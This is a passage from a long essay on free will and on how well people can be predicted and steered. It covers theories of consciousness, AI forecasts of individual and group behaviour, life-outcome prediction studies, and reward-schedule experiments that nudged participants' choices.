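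A will that depends on many regions working together would also have no single location. Later surgeons did produce something like an intention. Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported in 2009 that stimulating one part of the brain gave patients a strong desire to move, and that stronger stimulation made some of them believe they had moved when they hadn't. Brembs (2010) says dualism has largely become irrelevant and names Popper and the neuroscientist John Eccles as perhaps its last prominent defenders. He adds that its failure doesn't prove brains are deterministic.

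If dualism were true, someone who studied only the official's brain might be unable to predict her. Her friends probably still could, because an immaterial mind can have a settled character. Her mind could also be deceived or tempted, since it would still learn about the bridge through her eyes and ears. Her conscience would help cause her actions, and it might be impossible to dictate her decision by stimulating her brain.

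### Why chance is not control

Experiments that won the 2022 Nobel Prize support the view that nature is fundamentally probabilistic, and the Science and Culture Today article also infers from this that physical laws don't rigidly bind human choices. Even if that is true, it doesn't give people control over what they choose. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) notes that "which possibility occurs is still not under my control". Takács agrees that pure randomness would remove free will just as surely as predestination would.

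Aaronson points out that nobody thinks a radioactive atom decides when to decay, even though the timing is unpredictable. He also imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from radioactive decay. If an engineer replaced the radioactive source with a computer program that produced numbers with the same statistics, it would be odd to say that the robot had lost its free will.

Randomness could even weaken the official's resistance. Suppose she always judges that she should refuse, but one time in ten a random event in her brain overrules that judgement and she signs against her conscience. The entropy of her answer rises from zero to about 0.47 bits, so she is harder to predict, but she is also easier to exploit. If the company can put the certificate in front of her 20 times, and the random events are independent, the chance that she signs at least once is about 88%, which was also the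 company's chance of bribing at least one official out of 20.

Chance can still be useful to someone who controls what happens next. *Neurocognitive free will* (Hills, 2019) lists access to unpredictability, which people tune to serve their goals, as one ingredient of free will. A stuck chess player might consider a few moves at random and then check each one carefully. The random step supplies moves the player would otherwise have missed, but the player's control comes from the checking.

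### Penrose, Hameroff and the limits of computers

The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that human understanding involves something no computer can do. His argument draws on Gödel's theorem. For any machine that judges mathematical statements without ever making a mistake, a mathematician can construct a statement that amounts to "this machine will never affirm this statement". If the machine affirmed it, the statement would be false, and the machine would have made a mistake. So the machine can't affirm the statement, which means the statement is true, and people can see that it is.

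Penrose suggests that this ability comes from the process by which a quantum system with several possible states settles into one. He also suggests that the process involves gravity and that no computer could simulate it. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process is the basis of consciousness and takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help support cells.

Aaronson rejects both Penrose's logical argument and his biological theory. The logical argument assumes a machine that never makes mistakes, a standard no mathematician has met. Penrose himself couldn't consistently affirm "Penrose will never affirm this statement", though another person or a computer easily could. The biological theory relies on delicate quantum states, which calculations suggest would break down far too quickly in a warm, wet brain. Microtubules are also common in cells outside the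 brain, and Aaronson found no clear evidence that they have the special sensitivity the theory requires.

If Penrose and Hameroff were right, no ordinary computer could simulate every step of the official's thinking. That would support the argument from unpredictability more directly than any other theory of consciousness does. But a forecaster doesn't need to simulate every step to predict what the official will do. The official's colleagues may know that she will refuse without simulating any of her thinking. The theory also gives no reason to think that she would be immune to threats or false information.

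### Uncertainty without odds

Aaronson's own proposal concerns what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. Reasonable people can't agree on any odds for events that are uncertain in this way, such as contact with an alien civilisation within 500 years. By contrast, forecasters can give reliable odds on whether the last digit of a share index will be even three weeks from now. Aaronson asks whether physics could make some human decisions uncertain in the Knightian sense, however good the forecaster's technology became. He leaves consciousness unexplained and treats this unpredictability as necessary but not sufficient for free will.

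Aaronson proposes that some particles may carry quantum states that date back to the early universe and that nobody has ever been able to know. He calls these states freebits. In his account, a freebit reaches a brain and slightly disturbs a sodium channel, a pore that helps determine whether a nerve cell fires. Chaos in the brain amplifies the disturbance until it affects a decision. The forecaster then can't give odds for the decision without knowing the freebit's state, and can't find out that state without disturbing it.

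The forecaster also cannot copy the freebit and study the copy, because of the No-Cloning Theorem of quantum mechanics. A quantum bit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. Suppose a copier turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum processes act on each part of a combination separately, so the copier would turn this quantum bit into *a*|00⟩ + *b*|11⟩. But two copies would be (*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩)(*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩), which also contains the terms 01 and 10. The copier therefore fails unless *a* or *b* is zero.

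Aaronson says that he remains sceptical of the idea himself, but he wants it to be open to refutation. Any of these findings would count against it:

- Forecasters learn to predict people as accurately as astronomers predict comets, or to give odds for their decisions as reliable as the odds for radioactive decay.
- Physicists find a simple and complete description of the universe's initial quantum state.
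- Tiny quantum events turn out to take too long to affect decisions. Aaronson would accept a delay of ten seconds but not one of a year.
- Those events leave other traces that a forecaster could measure without touching the brain.
- Every quantum state that matters turns out to come from some ordinary object that a forecaster could have measured first, as when odd readings in a beam of light come from a faulty laser next door.

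The objection Aaronson takes most seriously involves a computer that holds intelligent conversations and breaks ties between equally good answers by using the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil's movements have no reliable odds, then neither do some of the computer's answers. Yet it seems absurd that unplugging the box would take away the computer's freedom. Aaronson replies that the gerbil is easy to separate from the computer's thinking, whereas a brain's unpredictable events may be inseparable from its thinking. He may be right, but neither the gerbil nor its equivalent in a brain contributes any judgement about right and wrong.

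Another objection is that if people were really unpredictable, advertisers couldn't manipulate them so easily. Aaronson grants that people are partly predictable. He imagines a machine that predicts what most people will eat, watch and wear but regularly fails to predict their most important decisions, and he thinks most people would still feel free. If the official's decision were one of those, the company couldn't know in advance whether its approach would work.

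A company that needs an official's signature might not need to predict whether a particular official will sign, if another would do. Even if each official's chance of signing were unknown but between 10% and 30%, a company that approached 20 officials who decide independently would have an 88% to 99.9% chance of getting at least one signature.

### Agency as a kind of control

Some recent accounts of free will don't require a soul or any special physics of consciousness. Closer to Truth's *Mitchell's Free Agents* reports the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell's view that behaviour emerges from the purely physical workings of the brain. Mitchell still considers people agents who act for purposes. In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) argues against the biologist Robert Sapolsky's picture of the brain as an algorithm that produces one fixed answer in each situation. In his view, people keep meeting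 situations for which no one could have set the answer in advance, so they adjust the algorithm as they go.

Mitchell's account, however, needs the future to be open. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that the universe is not deterministic. According to a Mind Matters (2025) review of his book *Free Agents*, Mitchell thinks quantum randomness gives the brain some "causal slack", though he accepts that randomness alone isn't free will. *The Disutility of Indeterminism* objects that this slack doesn't make people more responsible. On Mitchell's own account, the brain has to constrain small-scale randomness before a person can control anything. The objection seems right, and it means the most useful part of his account would still hold in a deterministic world.

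Paul Verschure, another neuroscientist, avoids the question of determinism by treating free will as a form of control that comes in degrees. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, argues that it evolved to help animals deal with others whose intentions they couldn't see. He calls it Responsible Autonomy and divides it into six capacities, which the official would use as follows:

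- **Active decoupling:** she can picture the bridge collapsing, though nothing in front of her shows it.
- **Endogenous drive:** she has needs and goals of her own.
- **Leeway:** she can think of more than one course of action, such as signing, refusing or asking for new tests.
- **Normative self-governance:** she can hold back an impulse because of a norm.
- **Diachronic integrity:** she keeps to her commitments over time.
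- **Experiential ownership:** she recognises the signature as her own act.

None of these capacities requires unpredictability. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, Verschure's companion paper, proposes a measure of leeway that falls to zero when a person can think of only one option or when the process that generates options loses its structure. Keeping commitments makes people easier to predict. One of the two papers opens with Noor Inayat Khan, a wireless operator in Nazi-occupied Paris. As The Brighter Side's *Free will is not an illusion* recounts, she could have left in 1943 after her resistance network collapsed, but she stayed and kept transmitting until the Germans captured her, and they executed her the following year. Someone who knew her well might have predicted that she would stay.

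The six capacities also suggest where a person is vulnerable. Someone in a hurry may consider fewer alternatives, so a deadline could reduce the official's leeway. If software issues the certificate and she only confirms it, she may hardly feel that the act is hers. These are plausible guesses, but most of the experiments that would test Verschure's account haven't been done. He also thinks that earlier experiments were too simple to reveal much, because a task in which people only respond to a stimulus can't show how they deal with one another.

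### Which accounts would help

| Account | Is behaviour unpredictable? | Is it beyond steering? | Does conscience have causal work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism and global workspace theory | No | No | Yes |
| Predictive processing | No | No | Yes, perhaps as a confident expectation |
| Integrated information theory | Not over a few seconds | No | Yes |
| Epiphenomenalism | No | No | The feeling has none, but the brain's judgement does |
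| Interactionist dualism | Perhaps, to someone who studies only the brain | Only against direct control through the brain | Yes |
| Penrose and Hameroff | In part, to ordinary computers | No | Yes, if moral insight works as Penrose thinks mathematical insight does |
| Aaronson's freebits | For some decisions, even in odds | No | No more than it would have without them |
| Mitchell | In part, in new situations | No | Yes |
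| Verschure | No | No | Yes |

Aaronson's proposal would help the argument from unpredictability most, followed by Penrose and Hameroff's theory and perhaps dualism. All three would support the premise that nobody can fully predict what people will do, but not the premise that controlling people requires predicting them. They would therefore help mainly when a controller needs one person's decision and has only one attempt.

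Almost every account of consciousness gives the argument from conscience some support, because almost all of them allow a moral judgement to affect what a person does. But the argument also needs the premise that no outside party can manufacture moral assent. Integrated information theory comes closest to supporting this premise, since Tononi and colleagues deny that a person who chooses by reflex after indoctrination has chosen freely. That agrees with Wolf's view of JoJo, whom a dictator raised to be cruel. Even if the official had not chosen freely, however, the company would still have the signature.

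## How predictable people have proved to be

Theories of consciousness leave open how often a forecaster would be right about someone, but researchers have measured this for acts as small as a key press and periods as long as a childhood. Several impressive results look modest when compared with a baseline, which is the score a very simple method would get, such as always giving the most common answer.

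### One choice ahead

People ought to be easiest to predict in psychology experiments, where they have a few options and clear rules. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) further trained on records of 160 experiments. The records contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, in tasks that ranged from gambling to memory tests. They then tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back from training. Before each choice, Centaur received the instructions and everything the person had done so far, and it gave a probability to each option.

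Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose. The figure was about 57% for models psychologists had built for particular experiments, and about 56% for the language model underlying Centaur, without the extra training. Centaur also predicted choices well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task or added an option.

Critics have mostly disputed what Centaur learned. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu found that it often did well without a description of the task, probably because it relied on patterns in the earlier choices, such as a habit of repeating the last one. When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always pick the letter J, Centaur mostly went on predicting what people had chosen under the original instructions. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a memory test on which people recall about seven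 digits, and it recalled as many as 256. When Namazova and colleagues had it complete whole experiments by itself, instead of predicting a real person's next move, its behaviour drifted away from that of humans.

These are serious objections to the idea that Centaur explains how people think. They matter less to a company that records a customer's every click, because its records contain the patterns in that customer's recent choices. The drift is more of a problem for forecasters, because a program that has to predict fifty choices in advance can't see each real choice and correct its mistakes before predicting the next one.

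### Trying to be random

The game of matching pennies measures how unpredictable people can be when they try. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random with equal odds will win half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does. In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played the matching side by looking for patterns in people's past choices. It won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%. That edge is small, but luck alone would almost never produce it over so many rounds.

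His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine. It sorted each point in the game into one of eight situations, based on whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched sides between them. If the player had switched the last two times a situation came up, or repeated their choice both times, the machine bet that they would do the same again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

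A player who knew this rule could use it against the machine. Suppose the player has switched twice in one situation. The third time, the machine predicts a switch, so the player repeats and is sure to win. The machine's record of that situation now holds one switch and one repeat, so next time it guesses at random, and the player has an even chance. If the player repeats again, the machine then predicts another repeat, and the player wins by switching. Alternating sure wins with even chances gives an average of three wins in four. Like Scriven's chooser, who defeats a forecast by working it out first, this player needs to know the predictor's method, but must also keep track of eight situations at once.

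People can get better at being random without knowing a method for it. Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu found in 1992 that students produced more random sequences when they played matching pennies against each other than when an experimenter asked them for random sequences. In a 1986 experiment by Allen Neuringer, people tried to type two digits in random order and then saw how their sequence scored on several statistical tests. Their first attempts were clearly not random, but after long practice they produced sequences that the tests could not distinguish from chance. In a 2003 study of 1,417 penalty kicks by professional footballers, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that a player's earlier kicks did not help predict the next one.

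The footballers had years of practice and strong reasons to hide their intentions, and Neuringer's volunteers had constant feedback. Shoppers, by contrast, rarely get feedback on how predictable they are. Aaronson's program, which correctly guessed 70% of people's key presses, probably gives a better idea of how people behave without such practice, incentives or feedback.

### What a group will do on average

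An experiment on persuasion might show two groups different messages about a climate policy, then measure the effect of the message by comparing the groups' opinions. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments of this general kind, with 119,330 participants who represented the American population. They described imaginary Americans to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and asked it how each would respond. They then compared the simulated groups as the original researchers had compared the real ones.

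GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the 469 real effects, about as strongly as pooled forecasts by people did. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't simply repeating results from those data.

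A forecaster can achieve a high correlation and still get the size of every effect wrong. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and the forecasts are 2, 6 and 10. The correlation is perfect, but each forecast is twice the true effect. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, GPT-4 usually got the direction of effects right but overstated their size about twofold, and human forecasters overstated it too. La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) points out that such an error ruins a forecast of a close election, in which a handful of votes can decide a seat. A party that only wants to know which of two slogans works better can still use the model, since doubling both effects leaves the better slogan ahead.

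GPT-4's forecasts correlated less strongly with the results of 15 megastudies, very large experiments that each test many interventions at once, though about as strongly as pooled forecasts by experts. taz describes these megastudies as field experiments, which observe people in ordinary life instead of through a questionnaire. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Chen and colleagues, whose language-model forecasts were right about 78% of the time across 276 economic field experiments. The forecasts were less accurate when an experiment involved ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The 78% is hard to judge without a baseline, because a forecaster who always predicted the result the researchers expected would probably do fairly well.

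The same review reports that when Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments, it recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is an average difference, such as a message raising donations, while an interaction is a difference that depends on something else, such as the message working only on young people. The weaker result on interactions matters a good deal for control because a controller needs to know them to treat different people differently.

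Knowledge of what people choose on average can also look like insight into individuals. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* reports an experiment in which Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read pairs of life stories and chose which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the first life in a pair. A model that picks the majority's favourite matches a random person 70% of the time, whereas two random people match each other 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The model could therefore be the better predictor without any information about the person whose choice it predicts.

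### Copies of particular people

A digital twin is a model given information about one person in the hope that it will answer as that person would. Simile, the start-up that promises to predict behaviour in any situation, grew out of a study in which Joon Park and colleagues built twins from two-hour interviews. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews and surveys matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 72.8% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time.

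Dividing the first figure by the second gives 92%, which may overstate how close the twins are to the best possible accuracy, because a forecaster can predict people's answers more reliably than people repeat them. Suppose someone answers yes to a question nine times in ten, at random. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

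Forecasts of people's answers also need to be compared with something harder to beat than random guessing. The digital twins in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which drew on more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 Americans, averaged 71.7% accuracy and easily beat random answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited many of the same Americans back for 19 new studies. They compared the full twins with models given only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and political party, and with a model given no information about the person. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so a forecast that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

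| What the forecast used | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Almost all of the twins' accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. The hundreds of personal answers raised accuracy by 0.002 over demographic facts alone, a difference that could be due to chance. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that also do so, but at about 0.2 it was still weak.

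Peng and colleagues explain that Park's group reported a much higher correlation because it calculated the correlation across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that parents should feed their children than that shops should close on Tuesdays. A twin that reproduces such differences will give answers that correlate well with anyone's over a long list of questions, even if it doesn't capture how one person differs from another.

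In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*, Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) showed 56 posts to 1,511 people in Serbia. They gave 27 language models descriptions of these people and asked the models to predict whether each person would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore each post. Averaged over the five reactions, the predictions were right 70.7% of the time. But most people don't do most of these things to any given post, and only 2.8% of responses included a share. Answering "no" for all five reactions every time would have been right more often than the models were, 79.3% of the time.

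In a second test, Bojić and colleagues kept only the cases in which people liked or disliked a post. People liked 69.7% of these posts, so always predicting a like would have been more accurate than the best model, which was right 67.0% of the time. The model's predictions still contained some information. It predicted dislikes in about 40% of cases and was right in about 47% of those, compared with 30% for a random selection. Bojić and colleagues summarise its performance with a Matthews coefficient of 0.29. This coefficient is a correlation for yes-or-no predictions, and it is zero for any forecaster who always gives the same answer. Older text-analysis programs reached 0.36, though they had the advantage of learning from the same people's reactions to other posts.

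A campaigner could therefore use the model to find groups with more critics than usual, even though assuming that everyone will like every post would produce fewer mistakes. The model would be a poor way to predict what a particular reader will do.

### From birth to fifteen

Predicting how a life will turn out is harder than predicting an immediate response to a survey or social media post. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by the organisers Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, reports that 160 teams submitted valid entries. The data covered 4,242 families in large American cities, with 12,942 variables for each family from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship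 and whether the family had been evicted.

The organisers scored the entries with R², which compares a forecaster's errors with the errors from giving everyone the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average)

R² is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than guessing the average for everyone, and negative for worse ones. Suppose three children have grades of 2, 3 and 4. Guessing 3 for all of them gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, or 2 in total. Forecasts of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 give a total of 0.5, which is 75% less, so their R² is 0.75.

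The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is based on squared errors, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model using four variables picked by an expert did nearly as well. The teams used many different methods, but their forecasts were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

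Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts of grades had failed. They divide a forecaster's squared error into irreducible error and learning error. If half the children with a certain record get a grade of 2 and half get a 4, the best single forecast is 3, which still has an average squared error of 1. This is the irreducible error. A forecaster who says 2.5 instead adds 0.25 of learning error, for a total of 1.25. A better method can remove only the learning error, and removing the rest requires different data.

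The interviews revealed three sources of irreducible error:

- **Later events.** Charles usually did his online schooling upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term that counted, he worked in the basement and played video games. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he got 1.75.
- **Facts nobody recorded.** Lola did better than the model predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. When she was small and her mother was mixed up in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning.
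- **Facts recorded too crudely.** Hennessey told the survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out. The model predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

Recording more about each child would have included Lola's neighbour, but it would have made forecasting harder in another way. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, the possible combinations of answers would far outnumber all the people who have ever lived. Almost no child has an exact match from whom a model could learn, and each new variable makes matches rarer.

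Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, predicted 484 outcomes from the same study and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen method did no better than guessing the average. Its median gain in R² over a model that used only the single most informative variable was 0.01.

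A few outcomes were much more predictable. The R² was 0.63 for whether the child's parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. For height, a model using only the child's sex and their height for their age at nine did as well as the best of the thousands of models, so complex methods don't explain the higher scores. Most of these outcomes change slowly or in a regular way, so the past is a good guide to them.

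Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods on about 2,100 families, and newer methods or larger datasets might predict better. But their test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. The models learned from children who turned 15 at about the same time as the children they were predicting, whereas an agency has to apply the patterns of one generation to the next.

### Who will have a child

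Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested whether better data would help. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, they asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models were trained on a detailed survey, with known outcomes for 987 people, and others on government registers of jobs, taxes, housing and family ties for about 4 million.

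In the survey, 22% of people had a child in those years, so a forecaster could be right 78% of the time by predicting that nobody would. Sivak and colleagues therefore used a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the people predicted to have a child that actually had one, and recall is the share of the people who had a child that the forecaster correctly identified.

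F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Among 1,000 people like those in the survey, 220 would have a child. The best survey model would predict a child for about 160 people, of whom 145 would have one, and it would miss the other 75. That is a precision of 91% (145 of 160) and a recall of 66% (145 of 220). Together these give an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 means nobody was identified correctly. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59.

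Both clearly beat a simple model that used facts such as age, partnership and number of children, which scored 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers. But another simple model, which used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have children, scored 0.64, and most of the researchers' survey models did not beat it.

Part of the survey's lead over the registers arose because births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high F1 score easier to get. After Sivak and colleagues matched the birth rates, the survey model still scored 0.63. So detailed official records on millions of people did no better than a survey of about a thousand, which had the advantage of including people's answers about their plans. A company or government can watch people without their consent, but it can't easily learn their plans unless they are willing to reveal them.

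### Chance, missing data and weak methods

Forecasts can fail for reasons other than chance, so Sivak and colleagues tried to measure how much of the outcome was due to chance. They simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and reproductive luck mattered. Couples who want a child may conceive in the first month or the thirtieth, some pregnancies end in miscarriage, and contraception sometimes fails. Even a forecaster with every relevant fact about these simulated people would reach an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey and 0.88 to 0.96 for the registers. The range depends on whether contraceptive failure accounts for 17% of births or 1%.

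The best survey model scored 0.24 below a perfect 1. On these figures, luck in reproduction accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of that shortfall. Weak methods, missing data and other kinds of luck, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, must account for the rest. The estimate could be too high, because better biology might one day predict some of what now counts as luck, or too low, because the simulation left out all the luck in the rest of people's lives.

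The prediction errors probably come more from information missing from the data than from weak methods, because different methods failed on the same people and new information helped. A language model and another advanced program that learned from whole life histories both scored 0.57 on the Dutch registers, slightly below a much more ordinary method's 0.59. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. Combining the models didn't help, and training on more than about 100,000 people added very little. But adding the register model's predictions to the survey raised the F1 from 0.63 to 0.68.

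The error that Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible is irreducible only for a forecaster who stops collecting data when the child is nine. Charles's move to the basement wasn't truly random, and a program monitoring his computer would have noticed it within a day. His mother did notice, and sent him back upstairs. The life studies therefore give good reason to doubt that anyone can predict a teenager's future from childhood records, but they are much weaker evidence about what a company can predict if it keeps collecting data on the teenager.

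### Averages, individuals and time

Forecasters do better with averages than with individuals, because individual oddities tend to cancel out. Averaging also helps when predicting one person's life, so it is easier to predict that a girl will get good marks in general than that she will get an A in mathematics. In the American data, the median R² was 0.06 for scales that combine several answers, such as one for material hardship based on 11 questions, and 0.02 for other outcomes.

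Averaging cancels out errors only when they point in different directions. If every twin is slightly too rational or too conventional, adding more twins won't correct the error. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ. A sample of about ten real people would give an equally good estimate.

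Accuracy also seems to fall as forecasts look further ahead. Programs can make useful guesses about the next choice in an experiment, do moderately well on births over three years, and do badly on most outcomes over six. But these studies measured different things in different people, and Cantrell and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how quickly accuracy declines with time. The exceptions suggest that the outcome being predicted matters as much as how far ahead it lies. A person's marriage or income may stay the same for six years, while a boy's grades for a single term can depend on which room he works in.

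A settled character may be one of the things that last, though none of these studies followed anything like the pharmacist's thirty years of refusals. A forecaster would have much less evidence about someone who had never faced such a choice, and a company approaching an official for the first time usually has the same problem.

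## How far people have been steered in experiments

Forecasters predict most individual lives poorly, but experimenters can measure steering directly by choosing an outcome in advance and counting how often people reach it. In the Choice Engineering Competition, whose results appeared in 2025, teams of researchers tried to make people prefer one of two options. The organisers recruited 3,521 people online. Each made 100 choices between the options and earned one cent whenever the option they picked carried a reward. Every team had to place exactly 25 rewards on each option, so neither was better overall. The participants didn't know that anybody wanted them to prefer one.

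The teams could still choose when the rewards appeared. Participants saw only the result of the option they picked, so they missed any reward on the other option. Each team therefore wanted people to find the rewards on its target option and miss those on the other.

### Two winners

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced the competition to find out whether mathematical models of learning steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. One rule of thumb is that first impressions last, so a team might put the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. A model allows a much finer search. In Q-learning, a standard model, people keep an estimate of what each option pays. After each choice they move the estimate for the option they chose part of the way towards what they got:

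new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose *a* is 0.2 and both estimates start at 0.5. Someone who picks the left option and gets nothing lowers their estimate for it to 0.4, and so becomes more likely to pick the right option next. A reward of 1 would have raised the left estimate to 0.6. The estimate for the right option stays at 0.5 in either case, even if picking it would have brought a reward.

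The rules allow about 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules of rewards. A computer can search among them by running simulated learners through different schedules and keeping the one that draws the most choices to the target. With simulated Q-learners, Dan and Loewenstein got 64% of choices to go to the target this way, compared with 55% for the first-impressions rule. A schedule designed for another kind of learner drew only 53%, so the method depends on having the right model of the learner.

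The method worked on real people as well as on Q-learners. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), Ohad Dan, Ori Plonsky and Yonatan Loewenstein concluded that using quantitative models was the most successful approach. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule relied on a model named CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration). It assumes that people judge an option by the rewards it gave in similar circumstances, follow trends, repeat their last choice, and sometimes choose an option just to try it.

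Another team, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), also says it won. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes the team's algorithm, which it based on a guess that people would stay with an option if they thought they understood its pattern. Colleagues who tried early versions of the task had kept saying they had worked out its logic, according to *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post about the algorithm.

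At first, the target gave a reward on every second click. The interval grew in stages to every fifth click, then shrank towards the end. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. The algorithm put the other option's rewards either on the same clicks as the target's, when someone following the pattern was least likely to switch, or in the last few trials. The 262 people who faced this algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time on average.

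Both teams could claim victory probably because Dan and Loewenstein had set up two contests, one for schedules fixed in advance and one for programs that could react to each participant. The CATIE schedule seems to have won the first, and the pattern algorithm the second. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that their algorithm drew about 5 percentage points more choices to the target than the best fixed schedule did. If so, the claim made for quantitative models holds only among fixed schedules.

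The pattern algorithm could use feedback and the fixed schedules couldn't, so the comparison doesn't show that intuition works better than models. When designers using intuition and designers using models both had to commit to a schedule in advance, they did about equally well. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the same team's best fixed schedule, also based on intuition, drew about 64% of choices and was not significantly worse than the winner. Technion UK says that the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on intuition alone, but that can't be true of all of them.

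The pattern algorithm's result is harder to reconcile with the argument from unpredictability, because the algorithm had no model of any particular person. It used a guess about what people in general find attractive and a record of what each participant had just done.

### The people who kept exploring

Participants varied widely around the average. The effect size that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly one participant in eight would have chosen the target less than half the time, while others would have chosen it almost every time. The designers could therefore rely on the algorithm to influence the group as a whole, but not any particular person.

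Participants who kept exploring earned more. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6. Clicking only one option yields exactly 25 rewards, and clicking at random yields 25 on average. Doing better requires finding rewards on both sides, and many of the other option's rewards were in the last few trials, so only people who were still trying both options could find them. Exploration may not fully explain the difference, since attentive people might both explore more and learn more from what they find. The difference was worth about three cents, so participants had little reason to resist.

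### One network to imitate people, another to steer them

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had reached almost the same figure five years earlier with machine learning, in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They used the same task, with 25 rewards on each option. They wanted a neural network to learn by trial and error how to steer people, but this takes far more trials than volunteers can supply, so they trained it on simulated people instead.

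Dezfouli and colleagues trained one network on the recorded choices of 484 people until it could predict the next choice well. A second network then repeatedly set rewards for this imitation, and scored a point each time the imitation picked a target option. When the second network set the rewards for 157 new people, these people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the imitation.

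The second network learned some of the tricks the other designers had thought of. It gave people several early rewards on the target, then rewarded them only now and then, which kept them there and saved rewards for later. It used up the other option's rewards when the person was unlikely to pick it. Some simulated players tended to try the other option once, find nothing and go straight back to the target. With them, the network placed a reward on the other option just after they left.

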